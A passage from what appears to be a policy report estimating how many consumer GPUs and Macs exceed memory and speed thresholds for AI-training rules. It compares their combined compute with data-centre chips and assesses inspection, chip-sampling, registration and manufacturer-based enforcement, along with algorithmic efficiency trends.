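| 32 to 24 GB | 13 | 2.1-fold | 6-fold | Macs with 24 GB, RTX 4090 |
| 24 to 16 GB | 82 | 4.4-fold | 12-fold | Macs with 16 GB |
| 16 to 8 GB | 184 | 2.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 8 GB gaming cards, older Macs |
| 1,000 to 200 TFLOP/s | 1.5 | from zero | from zero | RTX 5090 |
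| 200 to 100 TFLOP/s | 16 | 12-fold | 12-fold | RX 9070 XT, RTX 5080 |
| 100 to 50 TFLOP/s | 38 | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold | RTX 5070, RTX 4070 |
| 50 to 10 TFLOP/s | 141 | 3.5-fold | 1.7-fold | RTX 3060, RTX 4060, gaming laptops |

The number of devices rises most steeply as the memory threshold falls from 24 to 16 GB and as the computing threshold falls from 200 to 100 TFLOP/s. Of the 82 million devices added at 16 GB, about 53 million are Macs and 26 million are gaming cards. Apple's decision in 2024 to make 16 GB standard accounts for 28 million of those Macs, more than any other single cause of the increase. These are ordinary laptops, and most of their owners probably never train a model.

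The jump at 100 TFLOP/s is spread across many products. AMD's RX 9070 XT contributes about 3.5 million cards, and seven other gaming cards and a few professional ones contribute the rest. At 50 TFLOP/s, the RTX 5070 alone adds about 9 million.

The total grows most in absolute terms when the threshold falls to 8 GB. A third of the PCs in Valve's November 2025 survey had exactly 8 GB of graphics memory, which would be about 83 million gaming PCs. Another 57 million or so are Macs with 8 GB, nearly all bought before Apple raised the minimum memory.

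### Why a small change can add millions

Because people mostly buy cheaper models, the total rises steeply each time the threshold falls far enough to include a cheaper class of product. For example, about nine times as many PCs on Steam have an RTX 5070, which launched at $549, as have an RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999.

Memory also comes in a few standard sizes, so hardly any cards have 14 or 17 GB. Each memory chip on a current NVIDIA gaming card usually holds 2 GB and uses 32 of the data lines between the memory and the graphics processor. A card with 128 lines therefore has four chips and 8 GB, one with 256 lines has eight chips and 16 GB, and the RTX 5090, with 512 lines, has sixteen chips and 32 GB. A manufacturer can double the memory by attaching two chips to each set of 32 lines, which is why the RTX 5060 Ti comes with either 8 or 16 GB.

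The wording of a memory limit can matter more than the choice between two thresholds. A rule for devices with "at least 16 GB" covers about 106 million, but changing the wording to "more than 16 GB" reduces that to fewer than 30 million. At 8 GB, the same change would remove about 140 million devices, nearly half of the total.

Speeds are more varied than memory sizes, because manufacturers can switch off parts of a chip or change its clock speed. Even so, several popular cards are just below a step:

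| Change in the limit | Card added | Devices covered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 195 TFLOP/s | RX 9070 XT | from 1.5 to 5 million |
| 100 to 97 TFLOP/s | RTX 4080 | from 18 to 19 million |
| 50 to 47 TFLOP/s | RTX 5060 Ti | from 56 to 62 million |

Lowering the threshold by 2.5% more than triples the count in the first row. A manufacturer could get a card under the limit by slightly lowering its official clock speed, and owners could raise the speed again afterwards.

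A regulator could avoid most of this by putting limits in the gaps between products. A limit of 22 GB would cover almost the same devices as one of 24 GB, and the choice between "at least" and "more than" wouldn't matter. For speed, the widest gap is between the fastest professional cards, at no more than about 500 TFLOP/s, and an H100, at about 1,000. A limit of 600 TFLOP/s would cover no device in the census.

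### Requiring both limits or either one

The effect of combining a speed limit with a memory limit depends on which products exceed both. Nearly all gaming cards that reach 100 TFLOP/s have at least 16 GB, and every gaming card with at least 24 GB reaches 50 TFLOP/s. The table is based on the assumption that nearly all fast professional cards also have at least 24 GB.

| Limits | Devices above both (millions) | Devices above either (millions) |
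|---|---|---|
| 16 GB and 100 TFLOP/s | 17 | 107 |
| 24 GB and 50 TFLOP/s | 7.5 | 73 |
| 24 GB and 100 TFLOP/s | 5.4 | 37 |
| 32 GB and 200 TFLOP/s | 1.5 | 12 |
| 96 GB and 200 TFLOP/s | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Counting devices that meet either limit, instead of only those that meet both, raises the total six- to twelvefold, which is as much as moving either limit by a whole step or more. With limits of 24 GB and 100 TFLOP/s, 5.4 million devices meet both, and about 3.9 million of them are gaming cards. Requiring only one adds about 17 million Macs, which have enough memory but are too slow to matter much for large training runs.

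Combining a memory limit with a speed limit sometimes covers almost the same devices as using one limit alone. At 16 GB and 100 TFLOP/s, and also at 32 GB and 200 TFLOP/s, a "both" rule covers almost the same devices as the speed limit alone, while an "either" rule covers almost the same devices as the memory limit alone. At 24 GB and 100 TFLOP/s, both limits affect which devices are covered.

### How much computing power do these devices have?

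The devices above 10 TFLOP/s have a combined peak speed of about 8.6 million H100-equivalents. This is the sum of the speed bands in the next table, where each band's total is its number of devices multiplied by an assumed average speed based on the popular cards in that band.

| Speed (TFLOP/s) | Devices (millions) | Assumed average (TFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 or more | 1.5 | 240 | 0.4 |
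| 100 to 200 | 16 | 140 | 2.2 |
| 50 to 100 | 38 | 65 | 2.5 |
| 10 to 50 | 141 | 25 | 3.5 |
| All | 197 | 44 | 8.6 |

The total would be about 4 million with the low count of devices and about 14 million with the high count. The slowest band has the most combined computing power because it has so many devices, and the fastest has the least. A limit of 100 TFLOP/s would cover only 9% of the devices in the table but 30% of their computing power.

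Data-centre AI chips have several times as much. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), perhaps 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were already running. Those figures are now out of date. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to 12.6 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, and the total grew 2.6-fold over the following year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which implies about 33 million by mid-2026.

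Companies sold about 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, they would have sold about 10 million in the third quarter of 2026. Adding that quarter to bring the total up to the date of the census gives roughly 43 million by the end of September.

In *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, Liang (2026) reports that just over 60 very large data centres account for about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed total. That would imply a total of about 44 million, roughly in line with the estimate above, although some of those data centres are still under construction.

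Consumer devices therefore have about a fifth as much computing power as the data-centre chips sold so far, with a range of a tenth to a third. The 60 or so sites in Liang's report would have more computing power than all 197 million consumer devices combined.

The difference per device is just as large. The five biggest designers had shipped about 20 million data-centre AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The number of consumer devices above 100 TFLOP/s is close to that, but together they have only about an eighth of the chips' computing power. The gap is widening at the top. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, which have the computing power of 2 million H100s, or nearly as much as all 16 million consumer devices between 100 and 200 TFLOP/s.

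Smuggled chips may also deserve more attention than the fastest consumer devices. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Consumer devices at or above 200 TFLOP/s total about 400,000.

A fifth of the data-centre total is still a lot of computing power. If owners pooled 1% of the consumer computing power and achieved the 24% utilisation of the Pluralis-8B run, they could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about eight weeks. But this would require roughly two million devices of average speed, and finding that many willing owners would be far harder than finding the hardware.

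### How far to trust the comparison

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their dense 8-bit speed, while the census uses 16-bit speed. For most chips this makes no difference, because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. An RTX 5090, for instance, is about a fifth as fast as an H100 by either measure. But Epoch AI also accepts speeds for 8-bit integers, which NVIDIA's gaming cards process twice as fast as other 8-bit numbers. Using the integer speeds would raise the consumer total from 8.6 million to perhaps 14 or 15 million, although integers are less useful for training.

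Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have stopped working, but doing so would barely change the total. Its *Methodology* gives NVIDIA's AI chips a likely lifespan of three to six years. Even if every data-centre chip failed after exactly three years, the total would fall by only about one million H100-equivalents from 43 million, because companies bought nearly all of the computing power more recently than that. Installation delays have a larger effect. If chips take three months to install, about 33 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of September, and the consumer devices have about a quarter as much computing power.

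AI Impacts' estimate of about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s for early 2023 provides a rough check on the census total. TPUs made up less than 1% of that estimate. AI Impacts measured graphics processors at 32 bits, which for most NVIDIA gaming cards gives half the speed used in the census. Halving the census total to adjust for this gives about 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 2026.

These figures should not match so closely, since the devices in use have become faster over three and a half years. This is probably partly because the market data behind AI Impacts' estimate seem to include integrated graphics, which the census excludes for ordinary PCs. A billion PCs with integrated graphics at 1 TFLOP/s each would add 10^21 FLOP/s to the 2026 figure, and consoles would add about the same amount. The census total is therefore plausible, but AI Impacts' range is so wide that this check would reveal only a very large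 error.

The balance has clearly shifted from homes towards data centres since then. Most of the world's graphics computing power was probably outside AI data centres in early 2023, but by late 2026 most of it was inside them. Epoch AI's sales estimates add up to only 0.4 million H100-equivalents by the end of March 2023, or about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. That is about a tenth of AI Impacts' total, and the figure at 32 bits would be much lower.

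### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values. The numbers are totals in millions.

| Input changed | 8 GB | 16 GB | 24 GB | 100 TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (central estimate) | 290 | 106 | 24 | 18 |
| 130 or 350 million gaming PCs, not 250 million | 218 to 350 | 91 to 119 | 22 to 26 | 10 to 24 |
| Macs last 4.5 years on average, or none are ever retired | 267 to 301 | 98 to 110 | 23 to 25 | 18 |
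| Low or high shares for Mac memory | 290 | 99 to 118 | 16 to 36 | 18 |
| Macs counted by the memory macOS allows by default | 233 | 53 | under 16 | 18 |
| Consoles included | 439 | 211 | 24 | 18 |
| Phones included | 2,190 | 176 | 26 | 18 |
| NVIDIA's gaming cards rated with a 16-bit running total | 290 | 106 | 24 | about 50 |

The number of gaming PCs is the main source of uncertainty at the 8 GB threshold and at every speed threshold. At 24 GB, that number hardly matters, and the count depends mostly on how many Mac buyers paid for extra memory.

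The survival rate of Macs has only a modest effect. The survival rate of gaming cards is already part of the uncertainty about the number of gaming PCs, and could push that number above the high estimate. AI Impacts cites anecdotal claims that graphics processors last five years under heavy use and seven or more under moderate use. Its average of six years would imply about 430 million gaming PCs. But most of the extra cards would be old, so they would add much more to the count at 8 GB than at 24 GB or 100 TFLOP/s.

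The largest changes in the table come from definitions. Including phones multiplies the count at 8 GB by more than seven, and counting only the memory that macOS allows by default halves the count at 16 GB. Rating NVIDIA's cards by their speed when they keep running totals in 16 bits nearly triples the count at 100 TFLOP/s. A regulator can settle these definitions in the text of a rule, without new data.

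Several conclusions hold even if every class is at its low or high estimate. A limit of 8 GB or 10 TFLOP/s covers more than 100 million devices, while a limit of 200 TFLOP/s covers fewer than 4 million. Lowering a memory limit from 24 to 16 GB adds at least 60 million devices. Gaming cards make up most of the devices above 100 TFLOP/s. Data-centre chips have more computing power than all the counted consumer devices combined.

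The count at 24 GB is much less certain, with a range of 10 to 45 million, and Macs may not outnumber gaming cards at that level. Apple's sales figures for each memory size would narrow that range more than any other data.

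## How many owners and sites stand behind the devices?

The roughly 24 million consumer devices with at least 24 GB of memory are probably spread across about 16 million addresses, most of them homes. The world's data-centre AI chips are at perhaps 1,300 sites. Counting sites instead of devices therefore makes inspection look far easier for data centres, but hardly any easier for consumer devices.

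### Where the data-centre chips are

Epoch AI lists 99 large AI data centres, whose computing equipment has a combined power capacity of 15.7 GW. It counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 km apart, so visiting one site could mean visiting several buildings. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 79%.

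The rest is harder to count because smaller sites, below about 100 MW, attract less attention. If they average a tenth of the listed sites' computing power, there are about 1,200 of them, for a total of about 1,300. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's coverage alone gives a range of roughly 360 to 2,400.

Other counts suggest that this is about the right size. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a separate database of over 500 clusters and supercomputers. China had 42 clusters with at least 10,000 AI chips each at the end of 2025, according to Huanqiu's *我国网民规模达11.25亿人 互联网普及率突破80%*. Arnold's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (2026) counted 831 data-centre sites under construction, though not all are for AI.

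The chips have even fewer owners than sites. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Large sites are also visible in satellite images, where Epoch AI identifies them by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. It often misses sites below 100 MW. A hundred RTX 5090s at full load draw about 58 kW, less than a thousandth of that, so satellite images will not reveal them.

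### Who holds the consumer devices

Households have most of the devices. No survey seems to report how many qualifying devices each household has. The estimate therefore assumes that households with at least one have an average of 1.3 at the 8 GB level, where a family with a gaming PC may also have a Mac, and 1.1 at the 24 GB level.

Laptops can be hard to assign to a single site. Most Macs are laptops, and a company's MacBook may spend more time at an employee's home than at the office. The estimate counts it at the office, but an inspector who went there might not find it.

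Internet cafés have many devices at each address. HandyCafe's *How Internet Cafes Became Esports Centers Around the World*, an article from a company that sells café software, collects counts from several sources: about 132,000 cafés in China in June 2023, 7,773 in South Korea in 2023 and more than 45,000 in Vietnam in 2018. One unusually large venue in the Philippines opened with over 400 computers. If cafés in the three countries average 60 gaming PCs each (range 40 to 100), they have about 11 million (7 to 18 million). That would be around 4% of the devices in the census at the 8 GB level, located at only 0.1% of the sites.

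Cafés would also be among the easier places to inspect. China licenses them, so officials already have their addresses. Any list needs constant updating, though, because 45,000 cafés closed between 2019 and 2023. Cafés hardly affect the count at 24 GB because their owners mostly buy mid-range cards.

There are a few documented cases for other organisations, but no averages. Luo and colleagues' 96 RTX 5090s and the US Air Force's 1,760 PlayStation 3s are too unusual to represent a typical office. The next table therefore gives assumptions for devices with at least 24 GB.

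| Kind of organisation | Sites (estimate) | Devices per site (estimate) | Devices (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms of all kinds | 1.4 million | 3 | 4.2 |
| Animation, design and engineering studios | 250,000 | 10 | 2.5 |
| University departments and research institutes | 40,000 | 30 | 1.2 |
| Former mining farms and hosts of rented cards | 5,000 | 100 | 0.5 |
| All | 1.7 million | 5 | 8.4 |

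Only the last group and some universities would typically have enough graphics cards in one place to exceed the 16-chip cluster limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A rule on clusters could therefore involve thousands of sites, rather than the millions involved in a rule on individual devices.

Cryptocurrency farms were once a larger group. Most mining on graphics cards stopped being worthwhile in September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need mining. Many farms then sold their cards, often to gamers. Few of those cards have at least 24 GB of memory, since the RTX 3090 was one of the only gaming models of that period with that much. The farms' buildings may matter more now than the old cards, because they already have the power supply and cooling that a collection of newer cards would need.

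On a GPU rental marketplace, the person who trains a model doesn't own the card, so someone could break a rule using machines in a dozen strangers' homes. Visiting the owners would be a poor way to find that person. The marketplace's records would be more useful, because it must track which machines it offers and who pays for them.

### Owners and sites at three memory levels

The table applies these assumptions at 24 GB and similar ones at 8 and 96 GB. All its figures are estimates, with ranges in brackets. The ranges for sites combine the extremes of every input, including the number of devices.

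| | 8 GB | 24 GB | 96 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices (millions) | 290 (180 to 390) | 24 (10 to 45) | 1.0 (0.3 to 2.8) |
| Share held by organisations | 20% (10 to 30%) | 35% (20 to 50%) | 70% (50 to 85%) |
| Devices per household | 1.3 (1.1 to 1.6) | 1.1 (1.05 to 1.3) | 1.0 (1.0 to 1.2) |
| Devices per organisation's site | 10 (5 to 20) | 5 (3 to 10) | 3 (2 to 8) |
| Owners (millions) | 182 | 15 | 0.5 |
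| Sites (millions) | 184 (80 to 330) | 16 (4 to 37) | 0.5 (0.07 to 2.1) |

Each household counts as one owner, and an organisation with such devices is assumed to have them at 1.5 sites on average. The numbers of owners and sites are almost equal because most owners are households with one address.

Consumer sites have an average of 1.5 to 2 devices each at all three levels. Data centres have an average of at least 15,000 AI chips each, if about 20 million chips are spread over 1,300 sites. Raising the minimum memory from 8 to 96 GB removes more than 99% of the consumer sites, but there are still several hundred times as many of them as AI data centres.

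### What random visits can find

Suppose inspectors visit sites at random and always recognise a violation. The number of visits they need is

**visits = log(1 − desired chance of finding a violator) ÷ log(1 − share of sites in violation)**

If one site in 10,000 breaks the rule, a 95% chance of finding at least one violator requires about 30,000 visits (log(0.05) ÷ log(0.9999)). The total number of sites barely matters as long as it is much larger than the number of visits, so 30,000 visits would be enough for either 16 million or 184 million sites.

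Visits can find one violator without stopping the others. If one in 10,000 of the 16 million sites broke the rules, there would be 1,600 violators, and 30,000 visits would find three of them on average. To have a 95% chance of catching a particular violator, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the sites, or about 15 million.

The next table applies a budget of 10,000 visits a year to one thousand sites and to ten million sites. The first number is close to the estimate for AI data centres, and the second is within the range for consumer devices with at least 24 GB.

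| | 1,000 sites | 10 million sites |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between visits to a site | 5 weeks | 1,000 years |
| Chance of visiting a particular violator within a year | nearly 100% | 0.1% |
| Chance of visiting a particular violator within ten years | nearly 100% | 1% |

With a 0.1% chance of a visit each year, the penalty would have to be about a thousand times the yearly benefit of cheating to deter someone who weighed only expected gains and losses. Real people may be more cautious, but a determined group would probably accept the risk.

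If one inspector can make four home visits a day for 200 days a year, 30,000 visits would need about 38 inspectors, and a yearly visit to all 16 million sites would need about 20,000. Governments could pay for 20,000 inspectors if they thought the danger was great enough. But entering millions of homes without reason to suspect the residents would be much harder to justify, and courts in many countries would probably forbid it.

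Visits are much more useful when inspectors have a reason to choose a site, such as a record of someone buying 50 fast cards. If 1 in 100 sites on such a list breaks the rule, inspectors would need about 300 visits for a 95% chance of finding a violator. A careful violator could still buy the cards in small batches under different names.

### Shavit's proposal for sampling chips

An inspector who finds a gaming PC switched off can't tell what it was doing last month. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what a data-centre chip has done. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) would copy whatever part of a model's weights was in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. It would also record a hash, a short code that in practice only those exact weights could produce.

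The owner would keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would choose chips at random from a list of all owners, check them for serial numbers and signs of tampering, and read the hashes of model weights. For each hash, the owner would have to provide a training record that leads to those weights, and the inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training to check the record. They could do this on computers that both sides trust, so the owner wouldn't have to reveal the model or the data.

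A large run uses many chips, and a snapshot from any one of them can expose the whole run. Inspectors therefore need to check only

**s = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × M))) × (M ÷ T)**

chips in each round of inspections. H is the limit on training compute, a is the FLOP that one chip can do in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. The run needs at least H ÷ aT chips, and dividing by C, the total number of chips, gives their share of all chips. The part with f, the number of snapshots per chip per day, and M, the number of days between rounds, is the chance that a chip in the run has recorded at least one snapshot. The desired chance of detection is p. The calculation assumes a run of at least 2H, because snapshots taken before the run passes the limit don't prove anything.

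Shavit's examples use H100s, a 90% chance of detection, monthly rounds and one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. The table gives the number of chips inspectors would have to check each year.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 1,000 chips in total | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
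| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | run not possible in a year | 60 | 6,020 |

Inspectors have to check fewer chips to detect a larger training run. Shavit also considered a future with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Detecting a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days would take about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the world's nuclear inspectorate had in 2021.

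The world has since passed that amount of computing power. When a run uses only a small share of all chips, the formula reduces to a simple ratio:

**checks per year ≈ 2.4 × total speed of all chips ÷ speed needed to do H in a year**

Companies had sold 43 million H100-equivalents by September 2026. With that many, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would require about 330,000 checks a year, which is still manageable.

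The 197 million consumer devices above 10 TFLOP/s add up to 8.6 million H100-equivalents. By the same ratio, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 660,000 checks a year, or only one for every 300 devices, provided that inspectors chose faster devices proportionally more often. So few checks would be enough because a run of that size would need at least 150 RTX 5090s for a year, or many more slower devices. Sampling would be useless against someone who fine-tunes a model on a single card.

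However, those 660,000 checks depend on conditions that hold only for data centres, if anywhere. Inspectors need a list of every chip and its owner to choose a sample. Shavit thought such a list was possible because fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, and because most buyers of AI chips are data-centre operators, who can report sales and losses. The estimate of 1,000 checks per inspector also depends on finding many chips in one place or bringing them together.

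The proposal leaves out consumer devices because Shavit considered it unacceptable to police how people use their own computers. Shavit accepted that the system would miss small training runs as a result. Even many data-centre chips in use in 2023 lacked the security features the system needs, and governments might be unable to find those chips or add the features.

Two technical problems would remain if governments extended the system to homes. Nobody had a proven way to detect every fake training record, and the firmware could not reliably tell training from other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit suggested exempting some chips until someone solved the second problem. Gaming cards spend most of their time rendering games, so the exemption might have to cover nearly all of them.

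### Registers that already exist

Both random visits and Shavit's sampling depend on a register, and governments already run registers of very different sizes.

Nuclear safeguards, which check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, cover few sites and examine them closely. In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 inspections and similar activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. A similar number of visits in 2023 took over 14,000 days of inspectors' time, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or nearly five days each.

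Countries can regulate small holders of nuclear material more lightly than large ones. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Safeguards Activities in Japan in 2025* lists 2,177 facilities and other locations in Japan, but only 127 received national inspections, which took 1,954 person-days. Most of the others are minor users, who file reports twice a year. A regulator of AI hardware could similarly inspect large clusters and ask owners of a few cards only for a declaration, though honest owners would be the most likely to send one.

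Drone registration covers hobbyists as well as companies. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had 837,513 registrations in November 2025, according to its *Drones by the Numbers* (2025). Of these, 371,334 were for recreational flyers, who register themselves once rather than each drone. The Robot Report wrote in 2016 that registered operators owned an average of 1.5 drones. If that average still applied to recreational flyers, they would own about 557,000 drones. Anyone setting up a register of graphics cards would also have to choose between listing owners and listing devices.

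An address list also makes random sampling of owners possible. In 2023 the FAA used its registers to send a survey to up to 30 recreational and 30 commercial registrants in every US county. Without such a list, inspectors of consumer devices would have to visit homes at random, and most homes have no qualifying device.

Vehicle registers are far larger. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle licensing statistics* (2026) counts 42.3 million licensed vehicles in the UK at the end of 2025, more than the number of consumer devices worldwide with at least 24 GB of memory.

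| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Nuclear sites where the IAEA carried out checks, 2024 | over 1,300 |
| AI data centres (estimate) | 1,300 |
| Sites with devices of at least 96 GB (estimate) | 0.5 million |
| US drone registrations, November 2025 | 0.8 million |
| Sites with devices of at least 24 GB (estimate) | 16 million |
| Licensed vehicles in the UK, end of 2025 | 42.3 million |
| Sites with devices of at least 8 GB (estimate) | 184 million |

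Size alone is therefore not a good argument against registering devices, but vehicles are much easier to keep on a register. The Department for Transport counts a vehicle as licensed if it may be used on UK roads, which usually means someone pays tax on it. Vehicles also have number plates, so police and cameras can spot one that isn't on the register. A graphics card works just as well unregistered, and it sits inside a case where nobody sees it.

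### Regulating the makers instead of the owners

A regulator might not need to visit owners, because so few companies design the chips. Nvidia accounted for 90% of desktop graphics card shipments in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*. Shipments from all companies came to 24.3 million in the first half of the year. At the same share, Nvidia supplied about 22 million of those cards, too many for any inspectorate to visit their owners in six months. A government could instead order Nvidia to build the same restriction or activity log into every card.

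Nvidia set a precedent for such a restriction in 2021, when it began selling gaming cards that detected Ethereum mining and slowed it down. Shavit cites this as an example of control through firmware. But such restrictions can be defeated. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one card, and by May 2022 miners had software that bypassed it almost completely. The driver that Luo and colleagues modified is another example. A restriction built into the chip would be harder to remove, but it would take years to design and would apply only to new products.

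A rule that bound only Nvidia would also cover fewer devices than its share of shipments suggests, because it made only about a quarter of the devices in the census with at least 24 GB. The rest are mostly Macs, and AMD makes many of the faster gaming cards. The rule would therefore have to bind at least Nvidia, AMD and Apple, which is still far fewer parties than the owners of 16 million sites.

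Devices already sold are a bigger gap. An owner who doesn't want a new restriction can keep the old driver and firmware, and disconnect the computer from the internet if necessary. The roughly 24 million devices with at least 24 GB would stay outside the system until they wore out, unless their owners cooperated. If the rule made new cards less useful for training, the old ones would become more valuable, and people would have a reason to keep them longer.

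Resale makes devices harder to track, but it causes much less trouble for restrictions inside the chip, which stay there whoever owns it. Nvidia sells most of its gaming chips to other companies, which build the cards and sell them through distributors and shops, so it may never learn even the first owner's name. If a register began with perfect records for 24 million devices, and each device changed hands every three years, there would be 8 million transfers a year. If people failed to report one in ten, 800,000 entries would become wrong each year.

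Makers in other countries may be the hardest problem to solve, since an order to Nvidia has no effect on a Chinese company. Huawei already makes Ascend AI chips and uses them in its own data centre in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI estimates has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Moore Threads, also Chinese, sells a gaming card with 16 GB of memory. Such cards are a small part of the world market today, but a rule that bound only American firms would give people who wanted unrestricted cards a good reason to buy them. An agreement that included China could close this gap by having inspectors watch the factories, perhaps a few dozen buildings.

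## How fast do the counts change?

A threshold that covers few devices today may cover many more in a few years, because people replace old devices with more powerful ones. The computation needed to train a model of a given ability is also falling, so a device below the threshold can do more each year. This second trend is much faster than the improvement in devices, and will probably determine how long a threshold stays useful.

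### Falling sales of graphics cards

Shipments of desktop graphics cards fell by 9.9% between the second and third quarters of 2026, though they normally rise by 13.6% at that time of year (Peddie 2026, *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*). The main cause is a shortage of memory. AI data centres take a growing share of the memory produced, which raises the price of graphics cards and the rest of the PC. Many gamers had also bought early to avoid the price rises.

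Jon Peddie Research's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026) forecasts that annual graphics card shipments will fall from 44.8 million in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028. Shipments in the first three quarters of 2026 totaled 35.5 million, so if the fourth quarter matches the third, the year will end at about 47 million, slightly above 2025. If shipments then declined steadily to the 2028 forecast, about 84 million cards would ship between October 2026 and the end of 2028.

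Even so, the number of powerful cards can keep rising while sales fall:

**change in the count = cards sold above the line − cards above the line that go out of use**

No gaming card reached 100 TFLOP/s until the RTX 4090 in late 2022, so few cards at that level are old enough to wear out. The next table estimates how many gaming cards will reach that level at the end of 2028, starting from about 16 million in 2026. The low loss rate roughly matches AI Impacts' six-year lifespan, and the high rate matches a lifespan of about three and a half years.

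| Share of new cards that reach 100 TFLOP/s | If 15% of today's 16 million go out of use | If 60% go out of use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 million | 15 million |
| 20% | 30 million | 23 million |
| 30% | 39 million | 32 million |

The middle row is probably the most accurate. AMD's mid-range RX 9060 XT already reaches 100 TFLOP/s, but NVIDIA's more popular RTX 5070 and RTX 5060 don't. The count falls only if most new cards are weak and old ones wear out quickly. The mix of cards that people buy matters more than the drop in sales. Without that drop, manufacturers would ship about 17 million more cards over the period, but at a 20% share only about 3 million of those would reach 100 TFLOP/s.

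High prices also give people a reason to keep their cards longer. If shipments stay near 34 million a year, cards would have to stay in use for nearly six years on average to reach the 193 million that Jon Peddie Research forecasts for 2030.

The outlook for memory is less clear. Peddie notes that cheap cards have gradually gained the amounts of memory that only expensive ones used to have, and the firm assumes in its projections to 2028 that this will continue. Manufacturers could instead keep memory the same or raise prices to cover their costs. The number of gaming cards with 24 GB could even stagnate, because many of those in use are RTX 3090s and RTX 4090s, which NVIDIA no longer makes.

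Macs will probably add more devices to the 16 GB count than gaming cards will. If Apple keeps shipping 25 million Macs a year and 40% of them are MacBook Neos with 8 GB, the number of Macs with at least 16 GB would rise from 70 million to about 90 million by the end of 2028, even after nearly half of the Macs sold before the 2024 change in standard memory go out of use.

The fastest devices are improving more slowly. NVIDIA's top gaming card went from 71.2 TFLOP/s in 2020 to 209.5 in early 2025, or about 1.3-fold a year. That is somewhat below the long-run trend for hardware in general, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts at 1.5-fold a year in computing power per dollar. If the next generation arrives only in 2028, the top speed will have stayed the same for about three years.

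### Six times less compute each year

Better algorithms and better training data let developers reach the same level of ability with less training compute. The most useful estimate for this census comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's place on the scale depends on its training compute and on the quality of its algorithms and data:

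**capability = k × log(training compute) + b**

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods used to train it. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within one family, since the developer had used the same methods for all of them. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying the compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 5.9. So each year, a developer needs only about one-sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

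The estimate is very uncertain because only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. Llama 1 implies a fivefold reduction a year, Llama 2 fourfold, and Llama 3.1 20-fold. The range widens to between 1-fold (no progress) and 50-fold when statistical error is included. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

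Some other estimates are lower and some are higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. The study covered only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Ho later gave a best guess of tenfold a year, including later stages of training, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

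### The 60-fold estimate

The highest widely cited figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also drafted the agreement with the 16-chip cluster limit. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds, for each of several capability levels, the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line through those models shows how quickly the compute needed to reach that level fell. A weighted average of the slopes gives a reduction of about 60-fold a year, so the compute needed halves about every two months.

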